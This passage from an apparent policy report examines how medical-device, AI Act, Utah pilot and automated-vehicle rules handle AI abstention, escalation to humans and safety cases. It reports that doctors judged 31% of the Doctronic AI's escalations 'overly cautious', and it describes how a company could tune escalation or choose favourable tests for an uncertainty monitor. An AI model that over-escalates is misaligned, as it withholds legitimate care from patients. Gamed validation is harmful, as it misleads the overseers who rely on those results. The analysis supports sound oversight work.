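| Input quality | A description of any quality checks and how they suit the patients and setting | How many inputs a device may reject |
| Lost inputs | An explanation of the effect if a lost input could prevent an output | What the clinic should do next |
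| Thresholds and calibration | An explanation of how the manufacturer set them | Which method or level is acceptable |
| Subgroups | Performance by sex, age, race, disease severity, site and equipment | Whether some groups get fewer answers |
| Clinicians | For devices that aid a decision, a comparison of users with and without the device | Whether the comparison includes cases on which the device abstains |

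The FDA does not ask manufacturers to build in abstention in its recommendations on model development, labelling or validation. It also uses "uncertainty" in a different sense here. It wants studies of whether a device gives the same result under the same conditions (repeatability) and under changed ones, such as with another camera (reproducibility). A retinal program that misses the disease in five photographs of the same eye is repeatable, so these studies would not expose the error.

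The recommendation about test data is more useful for judging abstention. Under it, manufacturers should process test data only in ways that match real use, justify any exclusions by what the finished device does, and account for every enrolled patient. A company could therefore leave blurred photographs out of its accuracy figures only if its device would also reject them. The FDA could also see how many were left out. In the IDx-DR trial, sensitivity changed by almost five percentage points depending on how 33 such results were counted.

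After a device goes on sale, binding regulations require the manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The draft also encourages plans to monitor performance and shifts in the input data. The FDA generally does not require such plans for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The abstention rate would be easy to monitor because the manufacturer can measure it without knowing the correct diagnoses. If a clinic's share of unreadable photographs rose from 4% to 12% after it bought a new camera, the manufacturer would know that something had changed.

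### Changing a threshold after approval

The FDA's August 2025 guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is final but not binding. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing application. The company can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

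Suppose a retinal program gives no result for 4% of patients, and its maker wants to relax the image-quality threshold so that only 2% get none. US regulations require a new application if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Without a plan, the company would have to decide whether this change could. It probably could, because the extra results would come from lower-quality photographs. With a plan, the company would already have specified the permitted range of thresholds, the test images and the lowest acceptable sensitivity, and it could release the new threshold without a new application if the program passed the test.

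The assessment of likely effects should cover the reviewers as well as the model, because a test on stored images would not show whether a stricter threshold lengthens the specialists' queue.

A manufacturer can also build in several thresholds from the start, so that a hospital could choose a stricter one without a software update. In its draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends describing each of these "operating points", who may select it, and how users can tell which one is active. Two hospitals using the same device at different settings might refer very different shares of their patients, so the manufacturer's overall figures would describe neither well.

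### A regulated "no result"

Section 886.1100 of the US federal regulations (eCFR) places retinal diagnostic software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and sets binding conditions for it, called "special controls". The FDA's clearance letters for IDx-DR, *K203629* (2021), and EyeArt, *K200667* (2020), place both autonomous screening programs under this rule.

The controls require the manufacturer to manage component failures and operator errors that could lead to incorrect patient reports. Clinical tests must take place under the expected conditions of use, cover the range of possible outputs, and measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. The manufacturer must also train users to take good photographs, test whether the training works, and warn users about anything that spoils image quality.

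The controls do not mention ungradable results or limit how often a program may give them. They still make such results useful to the manufacturer, because acceptable accuracy would be harder to show if the program graded every blurred photograph. The labelling described earlier instructs the clinic to re-test or refer the patient as part of using the device properly. But the FDA regulates the manufacturer and not everyday medical practice, so its device rules cannot ensure that the patient gets an appointment.

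Abstention matters less to safety when a specialist will read the image anyway. The eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* describes software that only helps a clinician judge a suspicious area on a scan. If the software produces nothing, the radiologist reads the scan as usual. But a primary care clinic that uses a retinal program may have nobody who can read the photograph.

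### The EU's AI Act and device law

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main requirements for medical devices do not apply yet. An AI medical device will count as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and those classes need an outside assessment, so most diagnostic AI will be high-risk.

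Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the manufacturer must state the accuracy in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the manufacturer may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this.

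Abstention could satisfy parts of both articles, but neither requires it. A manufacturer could try to meet Article 14 with a clear display, good instructions and an override button. These measures rely on the clinician to notice problems that an abstaining system would have to detect itself. Article 15 comes closer to requiring abstention, because a device that withholds a finding from a damaged scan is failing safely. But the article sets no error rate for the cases a device does answer, and a manufacturer could also improve robustness by training the model on damaged scans.

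The AI Act applies in addition to the Medical Device Regulation. A manufacturer can combine the paperwork for both, and the body that assesses the device under the older law also checks the AI requirements. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, and it requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible and software to perform reliably in its intended use. A company that relies on abstention as a risk control therefore already needs evidence that abstention works. Technical standards adopted for the AI Act will be voluntary, but a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply.

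The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date, originally August 2027, is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing the device rules so that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. A manufacturer designing an abstaining device can therefore plan around the Medical Device Regulation with more confidence than around Articles 14 and 15.

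### The UK

The UK's binding rules, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, predate modern medical AI and do not require a system to abstain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has worked mainly through guidance and trials. In 2021 it published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices jointly with the FDA and Health Canada, one of which is to focus on the performance of the human and the AI as a team.

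Since 2024 the MHRA has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator work out together how to test products that fit existing rules poorly. Taking part is not approval. In 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. These rules could cover abstention, but for now a UK manufacturer has to justify it under general duties on safety and performance.

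### Escalation terms in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company to study a new use of AI. Its first medical agreement, with Doctronic, covers prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs. The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the prescription label or bottle, and an electronic record of past prescriptions. The patient then answers its questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health.

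The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets patients request a doctor at any point and lets pharmacists escalate any renewal to one. It also requires the system to escalate by itself when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, when information conflicts, or when the drug may be causing complications. Doctronic must follow these terms to receive relief from a state telehealth rule on referring patients.

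The escalation terms contain no numerical threshold and no general time limit for the doctor's reply, although urgent cases should get immediate attention. A slow answer could harm a patient who is about to run out of a blood thinner. If the AI cannot identify the patient or read the label at the start of the process, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. Unless the patient then requests a doctor, the system has abstained without deferring to one.

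Automatic escalation also depends on the information the AI receives. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that the prescription record may lack laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. If a hospital stopped a drug last week and the record does not show it, the AI cannot detect the conflict. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, without making either compulsory. It argues that many pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with little information, and that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The comparison with existing practice is only partly reassuring, because the memo also concedes that missing records matter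 most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

For some riskier drugs, the memo proposes fixed questions. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the AI would ask about unusual bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and medical procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. A rule like this needs no uncertainty signal and is easy to test, but it covers only the dangers on the list and relies on the patient's answers.

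In the pilot's first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals afterwards, so they may find a mistake too late to prevent it. In the third, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The first phase originally covered 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and that the office must still approve the move to the second phase. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision.

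### What the Utah results show about escalation

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and did not approve the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors considered 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% "overly cautious".

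If those percentages apply to all the unapproved requests, 100 requests would divide as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed or wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (72) | 65–66 | 6–7 |
| Do not approve (28) | 19 | 9 |

Doctors therefore had concerns about 9% of the cases the AI would have handled itself and 69% of those it escalated, so the escalation rule seems to separate the two groups well. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who could see the AI's recommendations. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides note that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, so some disagreements may reflect differences between doctors rather than errors by the AI.

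The state and the company view the needless escalations differently. The slides describe the system's overcaution as "good", and the Utah Office of AI Policy requires companies to treat escalation as the tool working correctly. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Unless the system can distinguish the nine needless escalations from the 19 justified ones, loosening the threshold will lead it to approve some of both. The published terms give no number for the threshold, so they leave unclear whether changing it would need the state's written approval.

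The office also states that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, whose performance measures include the share of requests the AI approves and the time each renewal takes. A company that wants good results on both has some reason to escalate less. Reporting the share of justified escalations alongside these measures would make it easier to notice if a company did so.

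Newer Utah pilots, in which AI may start certain treatments, have clearer tests. Two doctors must approve every prescription at first. A company can apply for lighter review only if, across hundreds of cases, the doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stops". Hard stops are fixed rules for blocking or escalating certain cases, such as a pregnant patient requesting acne treatment. This is the closest any of these regulators comes to requiring a validated abstention rule. However, it tests abstention only on a list of known exclusions, so a system could pass without being able to flag an unusual case that is not on the list.

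Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's escalation terms are therefore the main specific control on how this system abstains.

### Is a human reviewer a safeguard or a hazard?

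Regulators often regard software as less risky when a human reviews its output. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact, and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians (2026) also treats doctors' oversight as the main protection, and urged the board to preserve it.

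This view is reasonable because a doctor can phone the patient, consult records that the software lacks, and answer for the decision. But a doctor's name on a prescription does not prove that anyone checked it. Utah's agreement protects a provider from state enforcement even if they serve only as the named prescriber and never interact with the patient. Once a group of drugs leaves the first phase, a doctor's name can appear on renewals that no doctor has seen in advance.

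The other view is that the handover is itself a hazard, and that manufacturers should test it like any other part of the device. The FDA's draft supports this view. It warns that misunderstood or missing information can make a device unsafe, and recommends showing that users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply" the information they get. For a device that abstains, this information would include the message that there is no result. The AI Act's reference to automation bias reflects a similar concern.

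How much a reviewer lowers the risk depends on how many errors they catch, which a manufacturer can measure. Suppose an AI makes 50 wrong renewals in every 1,000, and a doctor with enough time stops 30 of them. If the workload grows and the same doctor stops only 10, the remaining errors double from 20 to 40, although every case is still recorded as reviewed by a human.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the deferral message led clinicians to miss more treatments than they did without AI. A manufacturer that counts human review as a risk control should therefore test the device with its intended users, include the cases on which it abstains, and measure the users' final decisions. For many imaging aids, the FDA's draft guidance recommends comparing clinicians with and without the device, but no binding rule in the US, the EU or the UK specifically requires the comparison to include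 cases on which the device abstains.

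## What do vehicle rules and safety standards expect?

Vehicle rules go further than medical ones because they require an automated vehicle to have a safe way to stop when it cannot continue. The newest rules also require the manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But none of the rules compared here sets a minimum accuracy for the uncertainty signal that might trigger a stop. The manufacturer has to choose that minimum and defend it in the safety case.

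### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's vehicle forum adopted two regulations with the same core technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

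Neither text binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. GTR 26 depends on national action. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and should explain in writing if it finds that it cannot.

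The rules contain few numbers. According to a March 2026 meeting report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on tests with a pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, quotes some of the requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving. A car that drives past a loading school bus clearly fails the second requirement, but the text does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

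Manufacturers must describe the operational design domain (ODD) in detail, including the roads, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. The vehicle must also detect when it reaches the edge of its ODD. Under UN guidelines from 2024, written in preparation for the new rules, a system should not start outside its ODD, should anticipate foreseeable exits, and should respond when a condition no longer holds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, draft guidance on the new rules lets assessors run their own tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. Tests beyond the boundary are the most useful here, because they can show whether the vehicle detects that it has left its ODD.

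A British discussion paper from September 2026 lists the reasons for bringing a vehicle to a mitigated risk condition (the UN's term for a minimal risk condition): collisions, faults, exits from the ODD, failed handovers to a person, and a remote command to end automated driving. The list does not include doubt about a single object. A manufacturer may treat such doubt as a reason to stop, but must decide how much doubt is enough.

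The manufacturer must also test the fallback "sufficiently". The draft guidance on this requirement became less specific during the spring. The revised explanation encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they test and how many, but it no longer mentions the number of users in a test or statistical methods for setting the sample size.

### Stopping in an unsafe place

Suppose a robotaxi loses a sensor and stops, as its designers intended, in the middle lane of a busy road. Regulation No. 185 requires a report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails, but this one succeeded. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, points out that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe location or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. The regulation also does not define an unsafe location. If another car later hits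 the robotaxi, the crash may have to be reported under a different heading, but a near miss might go unrecorded.

SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), another April proposal, corrects a draft that held some automated features to a lower standard than others. After leaving the ODD, all of them must still try to stop somewhere safe and obey traffic rules. However, the rules do not require the manufacturer to report an unsafe stop.

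The working group returned to the problem in July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it deleted wording about the chosen stopping place from the draft guidance and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision. It also added an example of a reportable failure, in which the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes.

This means reports are judged against the safety case itself. If the safety case lists "stopped in lane" as an acceptable result, a car that stops in a lane counts as having done what it should. In September, Canada proposed that safety cases list the possible resting positions, such as a lane, a shoulder or a parking space. It also proposed requiring the vehicle to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it. That would help an approval authority notice a manufacturer that relies too much on stopping in traffic.

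Without a definition of "unsafe", two companies could classify the same stop differently, and their figures would not be comparable. That is a fair argument for the narrower reporting rule, but regulators could avoid needing a definition by collecting the location and duration of every stop in a traffic lane. After an event like the San Francisco power cut, they could see how long each car had blocked the road, whether or not the company considered the stop unsafe.

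The rules require vehicles to store data about safety-related events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to GTR 26 requires them to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These images would help investigators see whether a closure sign was visible to a car that drove past it. But to judge an abstention rule, investigators would need to know how confident the software was, which images alone would not show.

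The guidance is still a draft. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption. A second phase of work, on the rules themselves, begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and draft amendments are due by January 2029.

### Handing over to a driver or a remote agent

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules divide automated features into those that need a "fallback user", who takes over on request, and those that do not. Features that need a fallback user correspond roughly to Level 3. If that user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

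Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, want clearer wording. Their September proposals would require the vehicle to stop itself when too little time remains for a handover, rather than give control to somebody who is unprepared. They would also change the test of whether the user is ready, which is currently contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the road or another relevant area. The user would instead have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. Simulator research supports this change, because it shows that drivers can take hold of the wheel long before they drive well.

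UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, is more precise. The car requests a takeover, and if the driver does not respond, it may begin to stop itself no sooner than ten seconds after the request, except in emergencies such as a severe failure. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At speed v, with the minimum wait, the car therefore travels

10v + v²/(2 × 4) metres

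before it stops. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that the amended rule allows, v is 36.1 m/s and the distance is about 520 metres. The car needs about 19 seconds to cover it. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study took 25.7 seconds to resume control, and would have found the car already stationary.

The car must thus wait at least ten seconds for the driver, but this minimum is not evidence that drivers are ready by then. The wait also makes early detection essential. If the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must request the takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. If the event is unforeseen, the car makes the request when it detects the problem, and a car that becomes uncertain about an object 150 metres ahead at full speed cannot wait for the driver.

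The rules on remote assistance are less settled. Another British paper sorts remote support into ending automated driving, managing a fleet, giving the vehicle information, and driving it. It suggests agreeing on definitions first and possibly adding requirements later for how a vehicle must behave when expected support does not arrive. That was the failure in San Francisco, and on the current timetable a UN requirement specifically for it may be years away. The rules already require the vehicle to have a strategy for detecting and following directions from police and other officials. The draft guidance lets manufacturers meet this requirement partly through remote staff.

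### European, Chinese and British rules

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, adds technical requirements for parking.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. Because this test uses an average, a vehicle could pass it while doing worse than human drivers in a rare situation, such as a flooded road. The regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with hazards that can arise when the system has no fault, including missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight. The measures it lists include slower driving, a stopping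 manoeuvre and remote help.

Manufacturers must tell the approval authority which conditions trigger a request to a remote operator. Of these rules, this one comes closest to directly requiring an abstention threshold. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, or ask it to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h after it has stopped, but may not drive it. Tesla's arrangement, in which staff can move a car remotely at up to 10 mph, would not fit this role.

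China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, gives more detail about where to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 vehicle has a similar order of preference, starting with a safe area. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

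After such a stop, a Level 3 car can use automated driving again only once somebody restarts the powertrain. This should prevent the car from driving off by itself when it can no longer detect whatever made it stop. Restarting after every pause would be impractical for a robotaxi company, which may be why the summary mentions the rule only for Level 3.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the general level of safety at that of "careful and competent human drivers" and leaves most technical detail to later rules. Under the Act, a request to take over must give the person enough time to prepare, and the vehicle must deal safely with someone who does not respond. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information. The government plans to start the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

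| Rule | Status | Who may take over or help | Where the vehicle should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Driver | In its lane, or out of traffic if it can change lanes |
| EU 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Operator on board or elsewhere, without driving | In a "safe condition" |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26 | Adopted June 2026, not yet binding | Fallback user, for some features | In a safe location, which the text does not define |
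| China's GB 44721:2026 | New types from July 2027 | Fallback user, at Level 3 | In a safe area or at the roadside, or in its lane after some failures |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Full scheme planned for 2027 | User in charge, or a licensed operator for vehicles without one | Left to later rules |

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The US has no federal regulation written specifically for automated driving. Its vehicle safety standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, while a safety case lets each manufacturer argue in its own way that its system is safe. Sidley therefore says the US "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may influence what regulators consider good evidence.

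On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket on new voluntary guidance. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and the agency plans to publish draft chapters before combining them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters cover safety cases, work zones, emergency responders, behaviour after a crash, and remote assistance. These topics closely match the recent incidents, but companies could legally ignore the guidance. NHTSA can still order or negotiate recalls when it finds a defect, so it can act against a poor abstention rule mainly after the vehicles are on the road.

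Binding rules on remote assistance are still mostly proposals. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed qualifications and training for remote assistants in 2025. Better training could reduce mistaken answers like the one in Austin, but a limit on how long a car may wait in traffic would do more to reduce the delays in San Francisco. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. If the bill passed, Congress or NHTSA would need to decide whether states could keep their rules on remote staff.

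### Standards for perception that falls short

Industry standards cover much of what the laws leave open. ISO 26262, the older standard, deals with malfunctions, such as a camera losing power. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a working camera whose software misses a pedestrian against a low sun. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) contrasts ISO 26262 with ISO 21448, which requires manufacturers to evaluate the risk that remains after they have taken safety measures.

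ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer should make the known hazardous situations safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard's remedies include better sensors, restrictions on where or how the function works, and a handover to the driver. If a car's cameras work poorly in low sun, its maker could add radar, limit the car's speed at sunrise, or keep the car parked until the sun is higher.

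An uncertainty monitor is attractive under this standard because, unlike a rule about low sun, it might respond to a hazardous situation that nobody listed. But this ability is hard to test, because developers cannot build a test from situations they have not thought of. They can only hold back some kinds of known situation during development, see whether the monitor responds to them, and argue that unknown situations are similar enough.

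ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. Unlike a conventional program, whose rules an engineer can inspect, a trained network depends on its data. Under the specification, developers should therefore set requirements for the data as well as the model, check for gaps, and keep checking after release. A developer who relies on an uncertainty monitor would need to show that the monitor's calibration data represent the roads where the car will drive.

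UL 4600, first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Its main author was Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the power cut. The standard calls for an independent assessment and for "safety performance indicators", which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a company might claim that its cars request help for at least 90% of blocked roads. If the measured share fell to 70%, the claim would be false and the company would have to revise either the car or the safety case.

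The UN's draft guidance now refers manufacturers to material on such indicators. The European Commission tested two simple ones on a US dataset of ordinary human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for the time left before a collision. These indicators show when a car is too close to others. They would not reveal a confident error on an empty road, so an abstaining system also needs its own indicators, such as the share of perception errors that its monitor missed.

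### How a safety case treats an uncertainty monitor

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. Hodge and colleagues describe how this works for machine learning. Engineers start from a hazard at the level of the whole vehicle, trace how a component such as a pedestrian detector could contribute to it, and give that component its own safety requirements. They keep training data separate from verification data, and independent testers check the finished model. The safety case must also explain how the vehicle will detect, during use, that one of the safety case's assumptions no longer holds.

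The best public example is SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues published it with a complete safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It runs only in a simulator, has a deliberately small ODD, and assists a human driver instead of replacing one.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in three steps. First, radar detects an object and estimates that the car will hit it in less than four seconds. Next, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution check examines that part of the image. The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because the autoencoder learned from the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK brakes only if the rebuilt image is close enough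 to the original.

The check exists because needless emergency braking is dangerous. If the network mistakes a traffic cone for a person, the car may brake hard and be hit from behind. The argument for this part of the system, which also addresses the opposite hazard, is roughly as follows.

| | Braking for something harmless | Not braking for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A following car hits the braking car | The car hits the pedestrian |
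| Claim | The check rejects objects unlike the training data | The network finds pedestrians reliably, and the check accepts them |
| Evidence | Simulated tests with simple geometric shapes | Tests on separate simulated images of pedestrians |
| Remaining doubt | Other objects may look more like people | Real pedestrians vary more than simulated ones |

Meeting the requirements in one column can make it harder to meet those in the other. In SMIRK, abstaining means not braking, so the system could fail to brake for a pedestrian in an unusual costume if the network detects the person but the check rejects the detection. Suppose the network finds 95% of pedestrians and the check wrongly rejects 3% of those. The system then brakes for about 92% of all pedestrians (0.95 × 0.97), so the network would meet a 93% requirement alone but not with the check. However, the check would also reduce needless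 braking. If the network mistook 40 of 1,000 harmless objects for people and the check caught 90% of these mistakes, needless braking would fall from 40 cases to four.

That may be a good trade-off for a driver-assistance system, since an attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK ignores. It would be a bad one for a robotaxi, which has no driver and should slow down after the same alarm. The safety case for a monitor therefore holds only for a particular response to its alarms, and a company must make the case again before using the monitor in another product.

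A robotaxi's safety case also has to cover the fallback. Suppose its perception makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres, and the monitor catches 90 of them. The fallback fails in 2% of those 90 cases. The monitor also causes 500 needless stops, and one in 1,000 of these creates a danger of its own. The number of dangerous events left is

10 + (90 × 0.02) + (500 × 0.001) = 10 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 12.3.

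If the monitor caught only 80 errors, the total would be 20 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 22.1. A catch rate ten percentage points lower than assumed nearly doubles the remaining danger, while doubling the fallback's failure rate would add only 1.8 events. On these invented figures, most of the testing effort should go into the monitor's catch rate. Writing the argument out this way helps identify the claims that matter most, even before there is good evidence for it.

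This method depends on dividing the system into components. Some newer cars use a single "end-to-end" model that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, so they may have no separate pedestrian detector for engineers to write requirements for. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for such systems, saying that they have limited transparency and that it is difficult to find the cause of an accident. A monitor could still check the model's inputs and planned path, but its makers would find it harder to explain why an alarm was right or wrong.

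### Can a manufacturer argue its way to safety?

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases because people who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that this confirmation bias is built into the task, and that engineers should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people aboard died. The safety case was recent, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must already be safe. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful kilometres could make the same mistake.

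A manufacturer has many ways to make its uncertainty monitor look better than it is. It can choose the unfamiliar objects for the test, and a monitor that rejects cubes and cones may accept a life-size poster of a person. It can also choose the human benchmark, because the UN's draft guidance on the "competent and careful" driver allows several methods of comparison without treating any as better than the rest. The monitor has no pass mark either, so a company could keep the combination of test objects and benchmark that gives the most favourable result.

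Defenders of safety cases accept much of this and propose changes to the method. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the safety case but making it shorter and more focused on risk. Others have developed forms of argument that include "defeaters", which are specific reasons a claim might be false. For SMIRK's check, one defeater would be "it rejects people who carry umbrellas". The developer must then test for this, change the system, or leave the doubt in the document for the assessor to read. This makes known weaknesses harder to hide, but it does not help with weaknesses nobody has thought of.

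An outside assessor may imagine more of them, since finding a flaw does not delay the assessor's own product. The UN rules provide for audits and let authorities demand further tests, and UL 4600 also asks for independent assessment. But an assessor who sees only the tests that the company selected will miss the same problems the company did. The most valuable outside check for a monitor would be a test on unfamiliar scenes that the developer has never seen.

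Regulators can use fixed tests instead of relying on a manufacturer's argument that its car is safe. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) finds both approaches in UN Regulation No. 157. The required following distance has a measure and a reference value, so a test can produce a clear pass or fail. General requirements have neither, and the manufacturer must support them with argument and quantified evidence. A fixed test is harder to argue around, but a company can tune its car to pass it, and a test scene is no longer unfamiliar once the regulation is published.

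Reports from the road can correct either kind of approval if they include the right events. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology". If a safety case assumes that the car almost always finds a good place to stop, reports of unsafe stops are the evidence most likely to prove it wrong, but Regulation No. 185 does not yet require them.

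## How many cases does it take to show that an abstention rule is safe enough?

The number depends mainly on how rare the errors have to be. Showing that a system is wrong on fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases it accepts takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error, and more if any errors occur. Requiring separate evidence for each patient group or combination of inputs multiplies the total. For road deaths, the same calculation gives hundreds of millions of miles.

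### 2,995 cases without an error

Suppose a hospital wants to show that selective risk is below a limit r. If the true risk were exactly r and the cases were independent, the system would get one accepted case right with probability 1 − r, and n in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The hospital wants the chance of such a lucky run to be at most 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

For a limit of 0.1%, n is 2,995. For small limits, n is approximately 3/r. At 70% coverage, the hospital needs about 4,280 cases in all. The 95% confidence means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being safe.

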